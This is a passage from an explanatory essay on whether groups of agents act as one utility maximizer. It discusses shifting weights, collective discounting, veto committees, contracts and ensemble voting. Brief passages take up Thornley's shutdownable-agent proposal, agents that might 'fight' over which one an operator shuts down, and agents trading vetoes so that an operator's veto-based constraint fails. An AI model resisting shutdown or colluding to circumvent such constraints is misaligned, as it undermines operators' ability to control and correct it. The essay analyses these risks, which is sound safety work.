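With equal weights, the part of this sum that concerns red cakes is ½ × 0.9 × U₁ + ½ × 0.1 × U₂. So once the robot sees a red cake, it acts as if the weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

| Allocation | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Score with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Score with weights 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30, 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0, 30 | 15 | 3 |

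In general, each observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to it. After a second, independent event with the same odds, the ratio of the weights is 81 to 1, so they are about 0.99 and 0.01. A party that assigned an event zero probability permanently loses its influence if the event happens. But a small disagreement may not change the decision. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, seeing red would shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The robot would still split the cake, because giving Alice the whole cake scores higher only when her weight exceeds ⅔.

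Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can produce the 27-27 policy. A robot with fixed weights would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the cake's color, split it, or be indifferent between two of these options. When the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so their relative weights never change and Harsanyi's formula applies again.

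### Whether the policy has one utility function

The robot can be described as a single expected-utility maximizer that believes someone tossed a hidden coin before the cake arrived. If the coin came up heads, Alice's beliefs about the world are true and her utility is the one to maximize. If it came up tails, the same goes for Bob. The starting weights are the probabilities of heads and tails, and the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 is Bayesian updating about the coin. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient exactly when it is optimal for a robot with such a belief.

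Critch admits that the coin is a fiction, and that it connects facts about the world with facts about whose goals matter, which many people would call a category mistake. Without the coin, the robot's utility for giving Alice the cake has to depend on the cake's color, although neither owner cares about color. Mongin's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the policy, because it requires the group to value an outcome equally in every state of the world.

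So whether the robot looks coherent depends on how an observer defines the outcomes. If the outcomes are "Alice gets the cake", "half each" and "Bob gets the cake", the robot looks incoherent because it chooses differently from the same three options on different days. If the color is part of the outcome, a fixed utility function explains all its choices. But that function is hard to discover from choices alone. An observer who arrived after several of Alice's predictions had come true would see a robot that served only Alice, and wouldn't guess that it had started with equal weights or that other evidence would have led it to favor Bob.

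The policy also relies on spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 in total, but it always yields 30 in total, and splitting the cake yields 40. Anyone who gives Alice and Bob equal weight will prefer to split the cake under any single set of probabilities. The result is therefore more convincing as a description of what the parties would agree to than as advice about what is good for them.

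Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, Alice should want to learn it before betting, and might give up some of her weight in exchange. A party may also gain by misreporting its beliefs. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob will want to back out, so the parties need something like a contract that settles the weights in advance.

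### When members differ in patience

Members can agree on what will happen but disagree about how much the future matters. An agent's discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility next period. Suppose the researcher's is 0.9 and the coder's is 0.5, perhaps because the coder's job ends soon. The group gives them equal weight, and each reward is worth the same to both when it arrives.

A group values a reward by adding its two members' valuations, and the members discount each period's delay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5. A reward of 10 now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the group. A reward of 14 next period is worth 14 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.5 = 19.6, so the group takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by one period, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 and the 14 is worth 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84, so the group plans to wait for the 14. When the next period comes, the group faces the original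 choice and takes the 10. An outsider could charge it a small fee to switch to the later reward and another to switch back, even though each member's own preference stays the same throughout.

The reversal happens because the coder discounts future rewards more steeply than the researcher, so the researcher has more influence over choices about the distant future. The group's discount factor rises from 0.7 for the first period of delay to about 0.76 for the second and 0.81 for the third, and it approaches 0.9 as the delay grows. Economists call this pattern present bias. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of people who repeatedly put off what they intend to do.

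Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any smooth group utility function, not just a sum of the members' utilities, must use one member's discount factor if it is time-consistent and respects unanimity. If all the members' discount factors differ, it must follow that member's preferences alone.

A compromise discount factor can make the group reject an offer that both members want. Suppose the group uses the average, 0.7, and someone offers 47 extra units of utility now and 100 extra in two periods, in return for 140 fewer next period. The researcher values this at 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2, and the coder at 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2. The group values it at 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2, so it turns the offer down. A similar offer exists for any discount factor between the two members' factors. Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and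 Yariv show that non-dictatorial votes over such plans are intransitive.

### Weights that change with the date

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) shows that "time-consistent" in this theorem combines two conditions. The group's preferences must be stationary, so that delaying two rewards by the same amount never reverses their ranking, and time-invariant, so that the group ranks future rewards by the same rule on every date. A group that gives up both conditions can still be consistent in the weaker sense of sticking to a plan.

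The group has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. In the example, the weights, rescaled to sum to 1, go from equal to about 0.64 for the researcher and 0.36 for the coder. When the delayed choice arrives, 14 next period is worth 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5) ≈ 10.6, which is more than 10 now, so the group waits as planned.

This is Critch's rule with discount factors in place of probabilities, and the weights can become just as unequal. After ten periods, the researcher has about 357 times the coder's weight. The group has one fixed utility function, the weighted sum of the members' utilities counted from the starting date, so an observer has to know that date to forecast the group's choices.

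Millner and Heal argue that the shift is fair when the members stay the same. They imagine twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who made the weights equal again when the twins were 70 would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada.

The planner is a more plausible model of groups whose members change. Millner and Heal's example is a country where each generation decides how much oil to extract and has no reason to keep the weights its predecessors used. A swarm that starts new instances every day and lets each batch decide how to spend a shared budget is more like that country than like the twins, so its operator should expect later batches to drop plans that earlier ones made.

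### People choosing for a group

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people show present bias when they choose for a group. According to their 2011 draft of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, 60 subjects made 38 choices each. Each choice set payoffs for the three members of a group, and the researchers then paid one other subject the amount for a randomly assigned member. To control the discount factors, the researchers used colored tokens instead of real delays. Tokens for later periods were worth less money, by an amount that depended on the member's assigned discount factor.

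In one choice, a group included members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third whose payoff was the same either way. The earlier option was worth 105 cents to each of the first two members, and the later one was worth 32 cents to the first and 144 to the second. When the experimenters delayed both options by one period, the payoffs became 21 and 95 for the earlier option and 6 and 130 for the later one. The delay gives the later option the larger total instead of the earlier one, so anyone who maximizes the total will switch, as more than a third of subjects did.

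Across several such pairs, 75% of the subjects were present-biased and only one was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about total payoffs, while the rest also disliked inequality.

The results fit the theory, but they are limited evidence about groups because one person made each decision, without group deliberation or bargaining. Millner and Heal add that people made each choice once and never revisited it, so the results test stationarity but can't show whether anyone would abandon a plan. They find more relevant evidence in a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. The study strongly rejected a model in which the household has a single discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift as Millner and Heal's rule requires.

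### Shared evidence and a shared horizon

Agents with opposed goals can act as one maximizer with fixed weights if they agree on the odds and discount the future equally. If they differ on either, they may fail to do so even when they share the same goals. The coder and the researcher placed the same value on each reward when it arrived, but their group still reversed its plans because they had different discount factors. An operator who wants a coherent group should therefore consider what its agents know and how much they discount the future as carefully as what they want.

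Sharing evidence can remove a disagreement completely. In an example from Mongin, two agents each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both agents draw a white one. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since that would require the other agent to have drawn white too. An orchestrator that knows the setup can infer from these two reports that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even and it should overrule the agents even though they agree with each other. If the agents hear each other's reports, they reach the same conclusion as the orchestrator.

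The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a general version in 1976. Agents that start with the same probabilities and update them correctly can't disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Instances of one model may start with nearly the same probabilities. Different models may interpret the same log differently, so sharing it won't necessarily bring them into agreement.

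Shared beliefs may also not be enough if they are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members that each use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Even if they all use the same set, a variant of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting their tastes.

A shared horizon is easier to arrange, at least when the agents differ in patience because of their tasks. If the coder is impatient only because its job ends tonight, the operator can give both agents the same deadline, or score both on the project's results at the end of the month.

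## Vetoes and contracts between agents

An orchestrator that maximizes a weighted sum will make one member worse off whenever doing so benefits the others enough. A group can prevent this by giving every member a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that a committee with vetoes chooses consistently but has no utility function, and that markets are such committees. In 2023, Wentworth concluded that the members would do better to sign contracts that turn the committee into a single maximizer. Other researchers dispute that conclusion.

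### A committee that keeps what it has

In Wentworth's example, a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, and each vetoes any change that makes the pizza worse for them. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse, so it keeps whichever it has. An agent that was indifferent between the two would accept either swap.

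Nobody can money-pump this committee. If a series of trades left it with the same pizza and less money, some member would be worse off, and that member would have blocked one of the trades.

In this small example, a utility function could still reproduce the committee's trades by scoring the plain pizza 0, either topping alone 1 and both together 2, with the committee refusing to trade between ties. This stops working once the options include small improvements. Suppose both members like basil a little. The committee will swap pepperoni for pepperoni with basil, but the mushroom lover won't give up mushrooms for either. Mushrooms would then need the same score as both, but those two need different scores because the committee trades one for the other.

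Wentworth adds that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. To find the committee, give each option a position on several scales, so that the group prefers X to Y exactly when X is higher on every scale. Each scale is one member's ranking. For the four pizzas, two scales are enough:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's scale | Mushroom lover's scale |
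|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

One scale wouldn't work, because it would rank pepperoni against mushrooms. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of scales that works. It is 1 for a maximizer that never has ties, 2 for this committee, and 3 for a similar committee that chooses among all eight combinations of three toppings. The order dimension can differ from the number of agents. Ten agents that hold only two different rankings still produce preferences of dimension 2, and a single agent that can't compare pepperoni with mushrooms could also have preferences of dimension 2.

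### Wealth as a hidden state

Some agents' choices depend on how they reached their current state. Wentworth imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The preferences become consistent if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as different states. The traveler has no preference between these two states because they can't move directly from one to the other.

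In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth, which is why moving credits between the coder and the researcher changed what the pair bought at the same prices. Neither agent would give the other credits for nothing in return, so the pair keeps whichever split it has, just as the committee keeps its pizza.

Vetoes protect each member's position against money pumps, but they don't protect the group's total possessions. Neither the coder nor the researcher would have vetoed the trades that let the outside trader profit by alternating prices, because each agent did better by trading than by keeping what it owned.

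### Gains that a veto throws away

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recount in *Why Not Subagents?* that the alignment researcher Nate Soares changed Wentworth's mind with the argument that a committee that never loses what it has can still miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose a client makes two offers to a pair of agents, a coder and a researcher. One offer gives the coder 3 credits and takes 1 from the researcher, and the other does the reverse. Each agent vetoes the offer that would take its credit, so the pair gets nothing. If they had accepted both offers, each would have gained 2 credits.

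The agents can also gain if the client will make only one of the two offers, with each equally likely. Each agent then expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 credit by agreeing in advance to accept whichever one comes. Soares argued that capable agents that value credits would find a way to make such an agreement.

### Completing the preferences by contract

Wentworth and Lorell develop the argument with an example about five pizza toppings. John and David start with cheese and get three chances to swap their current pizza for a random one. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

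Under the contract, John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each kind of offer comes up. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The last three columns give the chance of ending up with each topping.

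| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With vetoes | If both give way | With a randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

If both give way, the chance of anchovy falls from 9/64 to 7/64. David still gains slightly with these utilities, but he would lose if anchovy were worth 3.8 instead of 3.

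Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John always gives way, and when they sign the contract, David tosses a weighted coin that has a ⅔ chance of committing him to give way too. The chance of anchovy is then 9/64 again, and the contract only moves 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain no matter how much they like or dislike anchovy.

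The randomized contract also makes the pair a maximizer in Harsanyi's sense. If David's utility counts twice as much as John's, the toppings score 0, 4, 7, 7 and 12 in the order of the table. Pepperoni and anchovy tie, so the score is the same whether or not David gives way. Anchovy scores higher than mushroom, so John must give way for the pair to maximize the score.

The same exchange is possible whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. One member always gives way, and the other gives way with whatever probability keeps C as frequent as before. Such a probability exists because the frequency of C changes continuously with how often the second member gives way.

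A group that isn't strongly incomplete has a utility function. If it has no preference between A and C and none between C and B, then it has none between A and B. Its options therefore fall into tiers, with no preferences within a tier and a consistent preference between any two tiers. Numbering the tiers in order of preference gives the utility function. So if members keep signing contracts until no gains remain, the group becomes a maximizer.

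Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and leave a rigorous version to others. One gap is that a change from mushroom to pepperoni may affect later trades. In the example, the change doesn't affect the chance of getting sausage, because the two agents would swap any other topping for sausage.

### Where the argument can fail

The probability of ⅔ depends on the odds of each offer, and the members may disagree about those odds. If David is sure that nobody will offer mushroom, he gains nothing from John's concession and would only lose anchovy by making his own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might save the deal. But as with Critch's robot, bets between members with different beliefs shift influence toward whoever predicts better, so the group may not follow a fixed ranking of toppings.

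John and David are also inconsistent about the future. They think ahead when signing the contract, but then judge each trade only by the pizza it brings. Wentworth and Lorell think this fits cases where a designer or training process chooses the rules beforehand and the agents just follow them. Agents who planned ahead while trading would sometimes accept a worse pizza so they could trade it for a better one later. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, for example, a mushroom pizza would be valuable even to people who disliked it.

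That value would fall as the last trade approached, and it would fall faster if John and David learned there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. A ranking fixed at the start could make them worse off, so the contract would have to specify what to do at each date and after each new piece of information. The pair could still maximize a fixed utility function over final pizzas, but an observer wouldn't see a fixed ranking in their trades.

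Bargaining could also break down. With the utilities in the table, if John always gives way, he gains only if David gives way with a probability above 5/12. David gains at any probability, but he gains more the lower it is. So David wants a probability just above 5/12, and John wants 1. If neither compromises, they keep their vetoes and their incomplete preferences.

Private information makes this worse, because David can exaggerate how much he likes anchovy. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation will sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both. This holds for any voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy, as long as it is uncertain whether a beneficial deal exists. Contracts that reveal private information only under agreed conditions might help, but they could be expensive to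 write.

After the members agree on a deal, they need a way to enforce it. Once the pair has an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it than let it become pepperoni, so John needs to know that David can't back out and that the coin was fair. The contract must also take little effort to negotiate. With the utilities in the table, each member gains only 3/64, or about 5% of the difference between two neighboring toppings, so even a modest effort would outweigh the gain.

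### Whether incomplete preferences are a mistake

The dispute matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run before shutdown, and argues that competent agents trained this way won't give up anything to avoid being shut down. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, the proposal could fail.

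Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility. People often cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. But completeness is one of those axioms, and the theorem isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it also assumes completeness. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none.

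Completeness therefore needs its own money pump. Suppose an agent has option A and can't compare B with either A or A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than when it started. But its preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

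A committee with vetoes avoids this trap by keeping A, but it may miss improvements. If it must pass through B to reach A+, a better version of A, it never gets there, just as John and David never went from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Thornley uses "lacks a preference" differently, to describe an agent that chooses at random between two options.

Thornley answers that an agent can look ahead. If it knows that B leads to A+, it can choose B on the way to A+ without ranking B against A. If it doesn't know, it misses A+ but has no reason to change its preferences. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies mainly to a designer who can see ahead and sets the preferences of an agent that can't.

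Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose that in half of all cases, choosing B over A leads to an offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A over B leads to an offer of B+. A shortsighted agent that always makes the same choice, whether A or B, misses the better offer half the time, and only foresight would prevent this.

Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality and rejects resolute choice, the strategy of making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that an agent's current preferences shouldn't depend on past events. Thornley replies that a designer only needs resolute choice to be possible, whether or not it is rational. This reply seems right for predicting what an AI agent will do, if training can produce an agent that keeps to its plans.

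### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a general rule for such agents. The agent compares whole plans and discards any that is strictly worse than another available plan. It then chooses freely among the rest, without returning to anything it could have rejected earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

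An agent that keeps avoiding options it has turned down might gradually act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen shows that this can happen when unexpected options appear. Suppose the agent picks B over A+, believing that both are final, and then learns that it can swap B for A. It must refuse, because it could have had A+, which it prefers to A, so it now acts as if it preferred B to A. However, if the agent can rank options within each of several groups but not across them, its choice between the groups' best options always remains open, assuming that no chance events occur along the way.

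A reply posted under Petersen's essay objects that the agent completes its preferences immediately, by choosing a plan. After that, it behaves like an agent with a complete ranking, which may be the behavior that matters for shutdown. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

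Critch's geometric argument settles much of this disagreement for groups. It applies to a committee whose members are expected-utility maximizers, agree on the odds, and can randomize. If the committee avoids all dominated plans, then once it has a plan, it acts like one maximizer with fixed weights on its members' utilities. The committee's original preferences don't determine those weights, so they may differ if the same committee starts again from the same point.

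Petersen's rule also requires more of a committee than of a single agent, which only has to remember its plan. John can't follow a plan that goes through anchovy unless David will later give up the anchovy, so the committee still needs an enforceable agreement.

How a single agent with incomplete preferences should choose between gambles remains an open question. In the example with the two offers, the coder and the researcher both prefer a coin toss between the offers to no deal, although they would veto either offer alone. This makes sense for a committee, because each member just calculates its own expected gain. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) uses a similar example with apples and oranges to introduce conflicts between plausible principles for a single agent. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues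 that an agent should prefer the gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, even if it couldn't compare the actual results once it knew them.

### What economics shows

In a challenge to economists, Wentworth and Lorell argue that if markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts and charging for them.

Alignment researchers searched the economics literature for a general proof that markets lack a utility function and didn't find one. Gorman's condition and Jackson and Yariv's theorem rule out only particular kinds of representative agent. The coder and the researcher, for example, fail Gorman's condition but still act as one maximizer when their budget shares are fixed.

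Other results show that some markets have no utility function over total purchases. The pair whose totals violated the weak axiom is one example, and the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem implies that many more are possible. But these groups may not be passing up any gains. Competitive equilibria are efficient under standard assumptions, so once prices have settled, a broker can't offer a trade that makes some agents better off without making others worse off.

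A broker who arrives earlier could sell insurance against changes in the members' Negishi weights. In the example above, a windfall of 100 hours of computing for the researcher moved the weights from 1:1 to 1:6. Suppose both agents know beforehand that the windfall has a 50% chance of happening. If they can trade claims that pay out only if it happens and claims that pay out only if it doesn't, the equilibrium weights are 3:8 whether or not the windfall happens.

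| Coder's final bundle | No windfall | Windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 80 hours, 20 searches | 80 hours, 4 searches |
| With insurance | 60 hours, 8.6 searches | 120 hours, 8.6 searches |

The insurance raises both agents' expected utility, and the pair now maximizes the same weighted sum whether or not the windfall comes. Economists call markets complete when traders can insure against every event in this way, and Wentworth and Lorell offer "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences" as an alternative title. The claim holds for events that the agents foresee and agree on the odds of. If an operator introduces a policy that nobody insured against, the weights can change again.

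### Contracts between AI agents

None of these arguments comes with an experiment on contracts between AI agents, but they suggest what to look for. An operator could prevent broken promises by writing the exchange of vetoes into the rules that combine the agents' decisions, so the agents wouldn't have to understand the contract or intend to keep it. Shared logs would make the terms easier to check, and agents trained on similar data may agree more closely about the odds.

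Agents that can plan and send payments to each other might also reach such deals on their own. An operator who relies on vetoes to keep a group from pursuing a joint goal should check whether the members can trade vetoes. Soares and Wentworth agreed that simpler systems are different. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't negotiate over energy.

Short-lived agents are harder to bind by contract, since an instance that gives way today may not exist when the other side is due to return the favor. Irreversible choices cause a similar problem. If an operator will keep only one of two agents running, the one shut down can't receive anything in return later, so each may prefer to fight over the decision.

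Training can make an agent's preferences complete or keep them incomplete. Thornley notes that an agent trained to perform optimally when it can always tell what state it is in may settle on one action in each state, which counts as having complete preferences. To keep preferences incomplete, Thornley proposes lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, while hiding its earlier choices from it. The agent then does best by choosing the length at random.

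## Voting and averaging in ensembles

A committee with vetoes acts only when no member objects, but most ensembles vote or average, which lets some members overrule others. The choice of rule affects whether an ensemble is coherent and what goals it seems to have, even if its members stay the same.

Suppose three models rank three possible answers to a question.

| Model | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
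|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three models rank the answers A, B and C. Model 1 ranks them A, B, C, model 2 ranks them B, C, A, and model 3 ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, the ensemble prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which each model's ranking is consistent but no utility function can represent the ensemble's preferences. Like Gustafsson's job candidate, the ensemble would pay for a series of swaps that returned it to the answer it started with.

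Suppose agents vote on answers A, B and C in pairs, and each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other. If an orchestrator holds a vote between two answers and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

Such cycles may be rare. If each of three models picks one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%. Models trained on similar data probably agree more often than random rankings would. But someone who chooses the options the ensemble votes on can look for a set that produces a cycle.

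### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Arrow considered any rule that takes each member's ranking of the options and returns one consistent ranking for the group. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, a paper on how firms make decisions, lists the four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings the members might have.
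- Weak Pareto principle: if every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single member's preferences always become the group's.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of members, but more than one, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

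The case of three models shows why, if the rule also treats all models alike and all options alike. A two-to-one split must then have the same effect for every pair of options. If the group sides with the majority, the rankings in the table produce a cycle, and if it sides with the minority, they produce the same cycle in reverse. The only other possibility is that the group ranks the pair equally. But suppose two models rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. The group then ranks A equal to C and B equal to C, so it must rank A equal to B, although all three models prefer A to B. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that favor some models or options.

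Some voting rules violate independence. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Suppose three models rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins. If C is removed, A beats B by 3 points to 2. The ensemble's choice switches from B to A, although no model's ranking of the two has changed. An agent with a fixed utility function over the answers would not switch, for the same reason that it satisfies the weak axiom.

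The Borda count also helps explain what happens when developers train a model on pooled comparisons from many people. Under idealized assumptions, direct preference optimization, a common training method, favors the responses with the highest Borda scores when compared with responses from the original model. The weak responses in the training data can therefore affect how the trained model ranks the good ones. *Aggregation* warns that real data often violate these assumptions, for example by containing too many long or controversial responses.

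Dividing authority between members can also produce a cycle. In a 1970 example by the economist Amartya Sen, a prude most wants nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it than let a second person read it. The second person most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it personally than have nobody read it. If each decides about their own reading, nobody reading beats the prude reading, and the second person reading beats nobody reading. Both prefer the prude reading to the second person reading, which completes the cycle. An orchestrator could face the same problem if it gave each agent the final say over its own workspace and also followed the agents' unanimous preferences.

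### Restoring a consistent ranking

If an ensemble has an odd number of members and their rankings are single-peaked, majority voting ranks the options consistently and puts the median favorite first. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line on which each member has a favorite and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Suppose three models vote on the length of a reply, and their favorite lengths are 200, 400 and 900 words. The 400-word reply beats any shorter one with the votes of the second and third models, and any longer one with the votes of the first and second.

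The cycle in the table can't arise in this case. In the cycle, each of the three answers is some model's last choice, but when three answers lie on a line, no model ranks the middle one last.

The median is also hard to manipulate. The model whose preferred length is 200 words gains nothing by reporting 50, because the median stays at 400, and reporting more than 400 could only make the reply longer. Most other rules can be manipulated more easily. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if members can have any ranking and at least three options can win, then under every rule without a dictator a member can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

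Single-peaked rankings are plausible when options differ only in length or cost, but less so when they differ in several ways. If replies vary in caution as well as length, there may be no single ordering of them that makes every model's ranking single-peaked.

An orchestrator can also ask for scores on a common scale instead of rankings. These scores, from 0 to 10, match the rankings in the first table.

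| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The average ranks B first, then A, then C. If each model's score for an answer stays the same, the average is a fixed utility function and the ensemble is coherent. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the average uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The average is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights, so a model that scores everything between 4 and 6 has less influence than one that uses the whole range.

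The scoring scale must stay the same when the available answers change. Suppose the orchestrator rescales each model's scores so that its best available answer gets 10 and its worst gets 0. While A, B and C are all available, this doesn't change the scores, and B wins. If C is withdrawn, models 1 and 3 give A 10 and B 0, while model 2 does the reverse, so A wins. Asking a model to score answers side by side could cause the same problem, because the model may judge each answer relative to the others.

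An ensemble can vote coherently and still reach a result that every member likes less than an alternative. Suppose three models vote separately on three changes to a program. Each model values a different change at 3 and the other two at −1 each. The ensemble rejects every change by two votes to one, like a single agent that dislikes all of them. But every model would prefer making all three changes, because that is worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 to each of them and making none is worth 0. *Aggregation* notes that voting issue by issue generally isn't Pareto-efficient, even when members' opinions on each issue don't depend on the other issues.

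### Approval rules and apparent goals

Some ensembles only approve or reject. Suppose three screeners decide whether an agent may run a command, and each independently approves it with probability 0.6.

| Rule | Chance of approval | Utility implied by that chance |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 60% | 0.41 |
| All three must approve | 21.6% | −1.29 |
| At least two must approve | 64.8% | 0.61 |
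| Any one suffices | 93.6% | 2.68 |

The last column uses a method from *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. The method comes from research on business strategy and derives a firm's utility function from its members' utilities and its approval rule. The derivation has three steps:

1. Each member approves a project if its utility plus a random error is above zero. With the standard logistic error, a member with utility u approves with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).
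2. The approval rule combines these probabilities. Under unanimity, for example, they are multiplied together.
3. The organization's utility is the value at which a single person with the same kind of error would approve equally often, which is ln(s/(1 − s)).

Each screener mildly favors the command, but under unanimity the group looks like a single agent that opposes it.

For two members with utilities u_A and u_B, unanimity gives

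u = −ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−u_A − u_B)).

This is close to the smallest of u_A, u_B and u_A + u_B. If any one member can approve, the group's utility is close to the largest of the three. Neither is an average of the members' utilities, although earlier marketing research had assumed an average.

The voting rule can also give the group an apparent goal that no member has. Suppose a group has two members, one who wants replies to be as cautious as possible and one who wants them to be as bold as possible. If both must approve a reply, the pair seems to want moderate replies, but if either can approve one alone, the pair seems to prefer extremes.

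The paper also concludes that requiring unanimity makes a group more averse to risk. In its example, a project worth x gives one member utility 5 + x and the other −5 + 3x. Both are risk-neutral, so to each of them an even chance of winning or losing 10 is as good as a sure 0. But the unanimous group's utility is about 15 if the bet wins and −40 if it loses, an average of −12.5, which is the same as it gets from a sure loss of 2.5. To a group in which any one member can approve, the bet is as good as a sure gain of 4.4. The paper calculates that the unanimous group would accept the bet only if the chance of winning was at least 73%, while the group needing one approval would accept it at 11%.

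These figures assume that the group maximizes the expected value of its derived utility function. If the members instead vote on the bet before they know the result, each treats it as a sure 0, so the group approves it as often as it would approve a sure 0. To have an even chance of approval, the bet would need about a 58% chance of winning under unanimity and 25% if any one member can approve it. Unanimity is still stricter, but a utility function that fits the group's votes on sure outcomes can mispredict its votes on gambles.

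### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Several answers from one model can also form an ensemble. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is the same every time and how much varies between runs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. They also trained small models to imitate an optimization algorithm.

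They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

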